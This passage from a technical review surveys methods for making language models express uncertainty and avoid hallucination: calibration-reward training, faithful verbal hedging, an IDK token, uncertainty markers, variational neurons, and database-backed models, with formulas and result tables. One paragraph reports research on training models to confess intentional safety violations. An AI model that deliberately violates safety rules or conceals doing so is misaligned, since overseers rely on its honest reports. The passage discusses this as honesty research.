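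| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and reduced calibration error further. On unfamiliar tasks, however, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did better, but its AUROC on those tasks was already 0.65 before any of this training, and RL-ARC raised it by only 0.04.

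In a third model, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, training for honest confidence lowered accuracy. RLCR scored 52.1% on mathematics and RL-ARC scored 56.7%, against 59.5% for ordinary RL. The proof that the reward favours correct answers still holds, but these training runs did not reach the ideal it describes.

### Training a model to confess

Joglekar and others (2025) at OpenAI tried a different kind of honesty training, teaching a model to confess its own misconduct. Yona and colleagues report that models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but that this did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that training cannot make a model report errors it doesn't represent internally.

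That explanation is plausible, because a model that breaks a rule on purpose has the rule and the violation in its context, while a model that invents a year may have nothing that marks the year as wrong. But the failure to transfer does not prove that the information is missing. RLCR trains confidence in factual answers directly, and the resulting confidence scores partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's activations were slightly better than its outward signals at predicting which errors it could correct. A model may therefore have a weak signal about its factual errors that training it to confess violations does not teach it to use.

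### Matching the wording to the model's consistency

RLCR trains confidence against the truth, whereas faithful uncertainty compares a model's wording with its own consistency. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured this by comparing two numbers for each claim. Confidence is the model's consistency across further samples. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only how the model worded it. The score for a whole answer is

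faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

A flat statement that the boat entered service in 1934 has a decisiveness of 1, so if the model's confidence in that year is 0.2, the statement scores 0.2. If the model writes that 1934 is possible but doubtful, and a reader takes this to mean a 30% chance, the score is 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If every sample gives 9:40 as the departure time but the wording suggests a 50% chance, the score is 0.5.

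To compare models, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and weighted each group equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random. They sampled 20 further answers to each question and used another language model to judge wording and contradictions.

Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra achieved the best score, 0.70, on questions about obscure people and things, but it scored only 0.59 on real search queries. The models often hedged on answers that they gave consistently, and they stated others decisively even though those answers varied. All five models are now old.

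### Why faithful wording may be easier than finding errors

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that this goal is attainable even if perfect error detection is not, because a faithful model only has to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words to match. Everything that determines this confidence is in its weights.

They also argue that hedging preserves much of the utility that abstention loses. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Withholding all of them prevents 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. If the model instead gives all 100 with suitable hedges, the reader still receives the 60 correct answers and is warned that any of the 100 may be wrong.

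Two steps in this argument need more support. First, anyone can compute the confidence by sampling the model repeatedly, but a model that answers once has to estimate it without those samples. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a single answer suggest that this is at least partly possible. Second, answers given with 60% confidence are correct 60% of the time only if the model's consistency is calibrated. It was calibrated in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, but it often isn't after the training that produces an assistant.

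Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, showed that fine-tuning can achieve much of the goal. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions about obscure people and things, and estimated the confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradicted it. They then converted the confidence into a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "unlikely" for 0.20 to 0.30. Another model worked the phrase into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on the results. Making the data took 15 hours, and each fine-tuning run took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

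This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. All ten samples stay in the training data in their original proportions, so the model should learn to add hedges without changing how often it gives each answer. However, the labels apply only to the model that produced the samples, and later training on new facts would make them outdated.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
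| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, phrase within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

These faithfulness scores are for the same kind of question as the training data. The largest model scored almost as well on trivia (0.77) and search queries (0.76). Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

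The accuracy measure is generous because it counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the text. One of the fine-tuned model's responses was that it is "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. If Elsley had been the director, this response would have counted as correct, even though it suggests he was not. A user who asks for a name may also find it odd to receive only an unlikely one.

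### Confident errors and learned habits

Faithful uncertainty does nothing about errors that a model makes consistently. If every sample wrongly calls Vänern the largest lake in Europe, a faithful model should say so with certainty, and would get a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that they expect only better knowledge to remove. But Tan and colleagues found that these errors did not become rarer in larger models, so greater size alone may not be enough.

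The problem also affects models that read documents. If a false passage makes a model consistently wrong, as could happen in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a faithful model would repeat the falsehood without hedging.

Training that checks answers against the truth could help with some of these cases. RLCR penalises confidence in wrong answers even when all the model's answers agree, so a model that is often wrong about a certain kind of question could learn to be more cautious about similar ones. The published averages don't separate repeated errors from other errors, so it is unclear how often this happens. The entropy reward from Jenane and colleagues helps less, because it assigns low uncertainty to any answer that the model repeats.

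A model can also learn to express doubt without drawing on its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions a rare name. Such a model could score well on questions about obscure people, since its answers to those vary the most. The good scores on other question sets in Eikema's study are some evidence against this, but a rule about rare names could also work on those sets. A stronger test would change the model's internal confidence while keeping the question the same, and check whether the wording changes with it.

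### How stated doubt affects readers

None of these training scores measures whether people make better decisions. Kim and others (2024) studied this directly with users. Yona and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that expressing doubt in words can reduce people's over-reliance on a model when they are looking for information. Eikema and colleagues cite it, along with work by Steyvers and others (2025), for the claim that hedges help users judge how far to trust an answer.

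Less over-reliance means that people accept fewer wrong answers, but a hedge may also lead them to reject right ones. In the example with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, suppose that a hedge leads readers to reject half of each. They avoid 20 errors but lose 30 correct answers. If only 20 of 100 hedged answers were right, rejecting half of each would avoid 40 errors and lose 10 correct answers. The benefit therefore depends on discrimination, as it does for a filter, except that a reader can look up a doubtful answer instead of rejecting it.

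People attach different probabilities to the same phrase, according to survey data that Yona and colleagues used to check their measure. A model with well-calibrated confidence could therefore still mislead a reader who takes "likely" to mean 90% when the training data used it for 55% to 70%. Stating a number avoids that ambiguity but interrupts the text more.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model can attach its doubt to a single date or line of code. This is their reply to an objection some product designers may raise, that users prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. In the answer about the boat, only the year would need a hedge, and the visitor could still rely on the departure time.

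## A token for "I don't know" and uncertainty built into the network

Fine-tuned models express doubt with the same tokens they use for everything else, so software has to interpret the wording before it can act on it. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate IDK token to the model's vocabulary to represent missing knowledge. The model can put probability on this token at any step, just as it can on "France" or "1934".

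### How training gives the token a meaning

Cohen and colleagues start with a pretrained model, give the new token a random numerical representation, and continue pretraining on ordinary text with a changed loss. They don't need labels for what the model knows. The text supplies the correct next token at every step, and the software compares it with the token that the model considers most probable. If the two differ, the loss is

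loss = −(1 − λ) log p(correct token) − λ log p(IDK)

Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct token. Here λ is the share of that target that moves to IDK:

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

The constant Π caps this share. Cohen and colleagues set it to one half, so IDK never gets a higher target than the correct token. If the model's favourite is already the correct token, λ is 0 and the loss becomes

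loss = −log p(correct token) − log(1 − p(IDK))

The second term penalises any probability on IDK when the model had the right answer.

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model assigns a probability of 60% to "Germany" and 30% to "France". Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25.

| Token | Model's probability | Ordinary target | Target with IDK |
|---|---|---|---|
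| Germany | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| France | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| IDK | near 0% | 0% | 25% |

Training moves the model's probabilities a small step towards the targets. "Germany" loses probability under either target, but the new target puts a quarter of its probability on IDK.

Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but the formula measures how far the probability of the model's top-ranked token exceeds that of the correct token. If the model gave "Germany" 98% and the correct answer, "France", 1%, λ would be about 0.49. If it gave them 11% and 10%, with the rest spread over other countries, λ would be about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model towards IDK most strongly when it is confident in a wrong answer.

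With a cap of one half, IDK can still become the most probable token when the right answer varies between similar contexts. Suppose a model predicts the year a boat entered service, giving one year 20% and twenty other years 4% each, and these are the true frequencies for boats like it. The text gives one of the twenty other years in 80% of cases, and λ is 0.4 in those cases. IDK's average target is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, compared with 20% for the most probable year.

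### Results on factual sentences

The largest model was Mistral-7B, trained on a billion tokens of general text. GPT-4 reworded the questions in two of the benchmarks as unfinished sentences for the model to complete with the answer. Cohen and colleagues report precision (the share of given answers that are right) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). The table converts these into right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The semantic entropy baseline is a simple version that answers only when more than half of the samples share a meaning.

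| Benchmark | Original model: right / wrong | With IDK token: right / wrong | Semantic entropy: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 51.9 | 40.6 / 16.5 | 38.9 / 16.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 28.8 | 65.5 / 8.5 | 65.4 / 8.9 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 54.2 | 44.3 / 17.2 | 44.5 / 18.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0 | 52.0 / 19.7 | 52.5 / 24.1 |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 5.7 | 20.4 / 9.3 |

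On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% with no loss of recall. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the model lost 42% of its correct answers. The token's lead over semantic entropy was negligible on the first two benchmarks and clearer on the last two. Its main advantage is that the model answers once instead of many times, although it needs extra training. When Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral on the same text with the ordinary loss, its scores barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from new knowledge.

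On a group of standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and recall fell to 20.8%. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from the trained Mistral. The original model had given the same wrong answer in 68.5% of these cases and the right answer in 9%. Another 16% were harmless because the trained model had written a word such as "unknown" instead of using the token.

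### Small models and long text

Cohen and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Recall rose steadily with size, and precision rose only slightly. The two smallest models initially gave IDK a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and the corrections to the weights too large. Their predictions then moved towards giving every token the same probability, and at the worst point the 160-million-weight model got none of its predictions right.

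Cohen and colleagues suspect that a better starting value for IDK would prevent this. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) raises the starting value of a "don't know" token in a model that can pause for extra computation. It adds log(ψ′/ψ) to the token's raw score, where ψ is the token's assumed starting probability and ψ′ is the desired one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a desired probability of 10%, this adds log(0.1 × 50,000), or about 8.5. The two designs differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the same fix would have worked for the small Pythia models.

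Mistral's other abilities declined little. Its scores on three summarisation datasets fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points, from 37.2 to 36.9 on one. But Cohen and colleagues set the software to ignore IDK in this test, because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. The test therefore doesn't show whether the token can mark false claims in summaries.

### What is architectural about it

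The new token changes what the network can output. An operator can read the token's probability at every step, set a threshold on it, or suppress the token, without interpreting any prose. But the rest of the network keeps its structure, and the token has no meaning until the model is trained on its own prediction errors.

Some of those errors are not factual. If a web page reads "Sweden has beautiful cities" and the model favours "lakes", the loss treats this the same way as predicting "Germany" when the correct answer is "France". Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. The problem hardly matters in their factual tests, because the next token is nearly always part of the answer. In open-ended writing, a high probability on IDK could simply mean that several words would fit.

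The token also can't show where a claim came from. The model would give IDK a low probability for both the visitor's departure time, which it read, and the rank of Lake Vänern, which it recalled. The tests covered only base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant can break another confidence signal, so the token might need retraining afterwards.

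### Tokens and markers since 2024

In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (October 2024), Chuang, Sarma and colleagues added tokens from which software can extract a confidence score. They used the score to reject an answer or pass the question to another model, and they report better results on both tasks than with the model's stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities.

A token that can appear in the middle of an answer makes the model choose between answering and refusing at every step. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) moves the token to the end of the answer. Asked where the host of the quiz show *Pressure Pad* was born, the trained model answers "Glasgow, Scotland" and then adds the token, so the reader gets the answer and a warning.

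To build the training data, the researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer each question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they put the token after the correct answer in the training example. They also weighted each example by (number of right answers + 1)/6, so facts the model never got right counted a sixth as much as facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues noted that teaching a model new facts can encourage hallucination, and this weighting should limit that risk.

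The table shows how often the token appeared after wrong and right answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and precision.

| Test | Share of all answers that were wrong | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 70% | about 56% | 11% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82% | about 51% | 22% |
| SciQ (science) | 37% | about 22% | 4% |

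The token missed roughly half the errors on two tests and more than three quarters of those on SciQ. It also lowered average accuracy over the three tests to 37.0%, from 39.2% for a version with the same weights but no token. When the researchers put a relevant passage in each HaluEval prompt, the share of right answers marked with the token fell from 11% to 3.5%, so use of the token depends on what the model has just read.

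Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while it reasons, early enough for software to look something up before the model commits to an answer. The marker is a string of text, so this is closer to fine-tuning than to an architectural change. The reward for reinforcement learning depends on both the answer and the marker:

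| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If the model is right with probability p, it scores 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore raises the average score when p is below about 57%.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though part of this gain probably comes from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

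Guo and colleagues also compared ways of deciding when to look something up. The trained system flagged 88% of wrong answers and about a quarter of right ones. A probe on the untrained model flagged 86% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones, so training the model to signal uncertainty gave only slightly better detection than the probe. The trained model also made fewer errors to begin with.

The marker was useful as a trigger for retrieval. The untrained model answered 25.9% of 2,500 questions correctly without documents and 28.4% with documents for every question. With the marker as the trigger, the trained model answered 40.9% correctly and retrieved documents for 61% of the questions. But a second model, trained with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, stated a numerical confidence after its answer. It answered 41.6% correctly and retrieved documents for only 48% of the questions. In this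 test, a marker placed during reasoning therefore had no clear advantage over a number at the end.

### Models that respond to doubt but don't report it

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separates two abilities a model needs to use such markers. The model has to produce the marker when it makes a mistake, and change course once the marker is there.

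Four open models with 7 to 15 billion weights made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, each model wrote two percentages for its confidence that the step was correct and that the solution so far was correct. Theron kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each failed solution. In a test, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 solutions with known errors. The final data contained 2,017 solutions with an error.

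The models' confidence hardly changed when they made these errors. At the first wrong step it averaged between 95% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. Later steps are more likely to follow a mistake, so Theron compared only steps at the same position. The AUROC in that comparison was between 0.500 and 0.561. Using the step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7.

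To test the second ability, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced the model's two percentages, and let the model continue. Theron also had the models continue from sound steps to measure the harm from a false alarm. The two parts together produced 27,568 continuations.

| Model | Errors corrected after "95%" | After "10%" | Sound solutions still right after "95%" | After "10%" | Share of flags that must be right |
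|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

A low number made every model more likely to fix its error, but also more likely to abandon correct work. The last column gives the break-even point for a detector that inserts "10%" at the steps it flags. For Llama, each correct flag gains 10.2 percentage points and each false flag loses 13.0, so the detector helps only if more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of its flags are correct. The Phi-4 figures come from only 25 problems.

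When the models were told to re-examine earlier steps if confidence fell below 50%, the correction rate after a confidence reading of "10%" rose to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama and 38.5% for Phi-4, but only to 9.4% for Mistral. The instruction also made Llama spoil more of its sound solutions, so that it finished only 53% of them correctly. False alarms also accumulate across steps. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, a solution whose first five steps are sound has only a 77% chance of getting through them without a false alarm.

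An operator therefore can't get a reliable marker just by asking for it. A scheme that waits for the model to emit the marker will miss most errors if the model doesn't detect them, however well the model would respond after marking them. But Theron only prompted the models for percentages, and they had no training in when to lower them. Cohen's and Guo's results show that training can get models to mark many errors, at least on factual questions. Theron also tested no large reasoning models and did not check whether token probabilities or a separate review would have caught the same mistakes, so the models may have had a usable signal that the percentages didn't reflect.

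A separate detector can also provide the uncertainty signal, as the probes in Prasad and colleagues' system do. About 85% of the probes' flags were justified, which is above every break-even point in the table. However, those break-even points come from other models and a different task.

### Neurons that compute a distribution

A more radical design changes the calculation inside the network. Earlier researchers represented uncertainty in neural networks by learning a probability distribution for each weight, by switching off random units and repeating the calculation, or by training several networks and comparing them. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) puts randomness in the individual units of a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position after the attention layers have combined information from the text.

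An ordinary unit turns its input into one fixed value. A variational neuron calculates a mean μ and a spread σ, then draws a value at random:

z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. If μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, draws of ε = 1 and ε = −1 give z values of 0.9 and 0.7. If σ is 1, they give 1.8 and −0.2. The neuron converts z into its output, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

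Each neuron also predicts its next distribution from its recent values. Training penalises the gap between this prediction and the distribution the neuron uses. Another penalty keeps the neuron's activity within a set range, because the network could otherwise make no use of the random part or become unstable. In one comparison, better stabilisation cut a measure of activity in the third layer from 551 to 14 and made next-word prediction only slightly worse.

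To make a prediction, the software runs the network several times and averages the token probabilities. The runs also show how far the network disagrees with itself, which a standard measure called mutual information captures:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the separate runs

Suppose one run gives "lakes" 90% and "cities" 10%, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% for each word, with an entropy of 0.69, while each run has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both runs give each word 50%, the mutual information is 0. In principle, mutual information separates missing knowledge from a choice between suitable words, which a single token probability can't do.

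Ruffenach's tests were very small. The main comparison used about 20,000 examples of story prompts and stories, with five passes through the data. The variational network predicted the next token correctly 24.0% of the time, against 22.6% for a matching network with ordinary units. Its calibration error was worse in this comparison, at 0.051 against 0.035 for the ordinary network. In a test with only 2,000 examples, it was better, at 0.044 against 0.060. Almost all the final prediction came from the first layer, and the random parts of the deeper layers were nearly inactive.

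Repeated runs changed the most probable token about a quarter of the time, and the mutual information was above zero. Ruffenach treats both results as signs of informative uncertainty, but neither shows that the disagreement between runs is useful. Any network with random units will score above zero on both measures, and the ordinary network scores zero because it gives the same result every time.

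The study did not test for factual errors, and stories are poorly suited to such a test because many next words are acceptable and few are false. The calibration figures measure how closely the network's confidence matched its accuracy in predicting the next token. It is not yet known whether, on factual questions, such a network's predictions would differ from one another more when its answers are wrong than when they are right.

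## A model pretrained to look facts up in a database

An IDK token or a layer of random neurons leaves a model's facts in its weights, so neither can show where a claim came from. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn during pretraining to fetch many facts from a database instead of memorising them. The Cornell University team released the first version in May 2025. They call the design a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), though the name also appears as Large Memory Language Model.

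### From a sentence to a database entry

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769." An annotating model finds the fact and inserts a lookup just before it:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → 15 August 1769] 15 August 1769.

The lookup contains an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and a value (the date). This triple also goes into the database. The brackets, comma and arrow stand for four special tokens that the researchers added to the vocabulary.

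To build the annotator, the researchers first had GPT-4o add lookups to 1,000 documents. Some of these lookups were unusable because GPT-4o had the whole passage as input, while a model that writes from left to right has to form its question from the earlier words alone. The researchers briefly trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that this model predicted least well. They trained a second Llama model on the rest and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting database holds 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities.

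The trained model writes the opening marker, the entity and the relation. The software then pauses generation, searches the database, inserts the value and lets the model continue. The search compares numerical representations of meaning, so a search for "Date of Birth" can find an entry filed under "Birth Date".

### Why the value is masked from the loss

Adding lookups to the text would not by itself keep the date out of the weights. Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it fails to predict, including the tokens of the date. Zhao and colleagues leave some tokens out of this calculation:

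loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for the retrieved value and the closing marker, and 1 for every other token.

| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | yes |
| Opening marker, "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" | yes |
| "15 August 1769" inside the lookup | no |
| "15 August 1769" in the sentence | yes |

The training loss excludes the date inside the lookup, because the model would otherwise have to predict it from the question alone and could improve only by memorising it. The loss does include the copy of the date in the sentence, but the model can repeat that from the lookup a few tokens earlier. Suppose the model would give the right date a probability of 1% without a lookup, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it gives the date a probability of 99% after seeing the retrieved value, the loss is about 0.01, and memorising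 the date could hardly reduce it further. The model therefore learns to look up birth dates and copy the results.

This is also the main difference from giving a search tool to an ordinary model, which stored facts during pretraining and can still use them whatever the search returns.

The researchers tested the mask by training models on facts about invented authors. Ordinary training quickly lowered the loss on these facts, but with the mask the loss stayed high, which suggests that the model wasn't memorising them. In a related experiment, the researchers deleted the database entries for 5% of the invented authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about those authors, and the model's other abilities did not decline.

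Zhao and colleagues also varied how many facts they moved to the database, starting with those hardest for a standard model to learn. As they moved more facts, next-word prediction and factual precision both improved, and both were best when they moved all the facts they had annotated.

### Results with up to 382 million weights

The researchers trained four models from scratch, with 124 to 382 million weights, and compared each with a standard model trained on the same text without lookups. FActScore is the share of claims in biographies written by the model that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes factual statements, and in PopQA it answers questions about obscure subjects. The table gives scores in per cent.

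| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Same LMLM with the database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The LMLM came close to Llama 2 on biographies with about one eighteenth of the weights, and it beat both larger models on obscure subjects. The gain on T-REx is less certain, because the scores in the table count an answer as right if it appears among the first five content words. The share of completions with the right first token rose by only 0.1 points.

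With the database off, the model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements. Some answers are easy to guess from the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The mask covers only the values the annotator marked, so the model learns other facts in the usual way.

The most common alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The researchers compared the two methods at a model size of 355 million weights.

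| Method | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with four Wikipedia passages | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

Retrieving passages worked much better than the LMLM on T-REx, probably because the test's statements come word for word from Wikipedia and a search can find the original sentence. The LMLM did better on the other two tests. But this comparison used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data and wasn't trained to use retrieved passages.

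Moving facts out of the weights did no measurable harm to language understanding. The LMLM with 382 million weights averaged 37.8% on five standard tests, and the standard model averaged 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so even a model that lost all its ability would score only about 7 points lower.

### Why most biographical claims were still unsupported

A FActScore of 31.9 means that the source did not support about two thirds of the LMLM's claims. The LMLM made about 34 claims per biography, roughly 11 of them supported, while the standard model made about 32, roughly 5 of them supported. The number of unsupported claims therefore fell only from about 27 to 23 per biography. Some of these may be true but missing from the source.

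A sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura shows several ways a claim can go wrong. The model looked up his birth date, received 27 January 1997 and repeated it. It then queried the database for "Joined Club Year" and received the name of a club, Kawasaki Frontale. The sentence needed a year, so the model wrote 2013, which the database had not supplied. It also wrote that Itakura had played baseball as a boy, without looking anything up.

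The wrong match happened because the software accepts the closest triple if its similarity to the question is at least 0.6, and a question about the year he joined a club resembles a stored fact about which club he joined. If no triple reaches 0.6, the software inserts the word "unknown" and the model continues writing. Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage that software can detect these failures. But the model wasn't trained in what to do after one, so it can still guess.

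Stricter matching did not increase the share of supported claims. When the researchers allowed the 382-million-weight model to write only questions that existed in the database, 31.3% of its claims were supported, compared with 32.7% with loose matching (both without FActScore's penalty for short answers). The model also made fewer claims, about 28 per biography.

A model also has to start a lookup when it needs one. For the biographies, the researchers raised the score of the marker that opens a lookup by 5, which multiplies its odds by about 150. For T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word. The model could therefore do worse without these interventions.

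The model can't look up many claims, because the database stores only short facts about named entities. It can hold Napoleon's birth date, but an explanation of why he invaded Russia doesn't fit into an entity, a relation and a value. The model has to produce such explanations from its weights, as an ordinary model does.

### A larger version without triples

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the triples. One small model identifies the words in a document that state a fact, such as "15 August 1769", and another writes a question that those words answer. The main network learns to produce a single marker before such words, and its activations at the marker serve as the query.

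Training pulls these activations, f, towards the activations for the matching question, q, and away from those for the other questions in the batch:

loss = −log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / τ)]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The full method averages this loss with the same loss calculated from questions to facts, and adds the usual next-word loss with the facts masked. When the model writes, the software finds the stored entry with the closest activations and inserts its words, which come verbatim from a source document.

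Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt the triple-based method with some engineering improvements, which is a partial replication. All the models in the table have 360 million weights, and the scores are percentages. SimpleQA here is a checked version of the hard factual questions that Obeso and colleagues used.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Wikipedia only | 10.0 | 46.3 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
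| Triple-based LMLM, rebuilt | 22.9 | 47.4 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia only | 34.2 | 47.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| Same Co-LMLM with the database off | 18.7 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard, web text | 11.9 | 50.5 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Co-LMLM, web text | 33.3 | 54.5 | 50.6 | 21.7 |

The rebuilt model again had about twice the standard model's FActScore, but it scored well below the 31.9 in the original study. Its gain on T-REx was only 1.1 points. The two studies used different network designs and training schedules, so the difference between their results may not reflect a flaw in either.

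Co-LMLM did better than the rebuilt version on every test except T-REx, where they tied. But part of its gain on biographies did not come from lookups, because it still scored 18.7 with the database off, compared with 10.0 for the standard model. The experiments don't explain this, but the model may have learned to make vaguer claims that a source is more likely to support.

The web-text models were trained on 90 billion tokens, and Feldman and colleagues built a database of about 2.2 billion entries from the web text and Wikipedia. This larger database greatly improved next-word prediction on web text, but the factual tests used the default database of about 240 million Wikipedia entries. More varied training text raised most of Co-LMLM's scores but slightly lowered its FActScore.

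Feldman and colleagues point out that the model's score of 21.7% on SimpleQA is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA was designed to measure what models recall from their weights, so the comparison is between a small model with a database and much larger models without one. It shows that a database can replace much memorised knowledge on such questions, though the small model still failed to answer nearly four in five of them correctly.

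Most of the web-text model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from missed lookups, and the model rarely misused a correct fact after retrieving it. Forcing a lookup before the answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Wrong matches are harder to diagnose than in the original design, where an engineer can read "Joined Club Year" next to the name of a club and see what went wrong. The web-text model gives only a list of activations, which shows the answer but not the query.

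### Teaching lookups to an existing model

Pretraining a new model is expensive, and many organisations already have a database they trust. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) therefore fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to query a given database. They used YAGO, a general knowledge base with about 109 million facts, and PrimeKG, a medical one with about 4 million.

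GPT-5 mini wrote the training text from the database, in short encyclopedic paragraphs with each fact marked. The YAGO set has 36,929 paragraphs. Each of its 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. The retrieved value appears directly in the sentence, and the loss excludes it, as in the Cornell models. In 10% of lookups, the researchers replaced the value with a failure token. This taught the model to continue from memory after a failed lookup, and software can use the token to detect when it does so.

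The table shows results for the model with 4 billion weights. In the retrieval version, software put all the database's facts about the subject into the prompt.

| Version | PopQA | FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.4% | 24.2% | 39 |
| Retrieval | 56.2% | 56.8% | 33 |
| KARLA | 80.9% | 58.9% | 41 |
| KARLA without descriptions | 67.0% | 39.1% | 40 |
| KARLA with every lookup failing | 24.7% | 33.8% | 40 |

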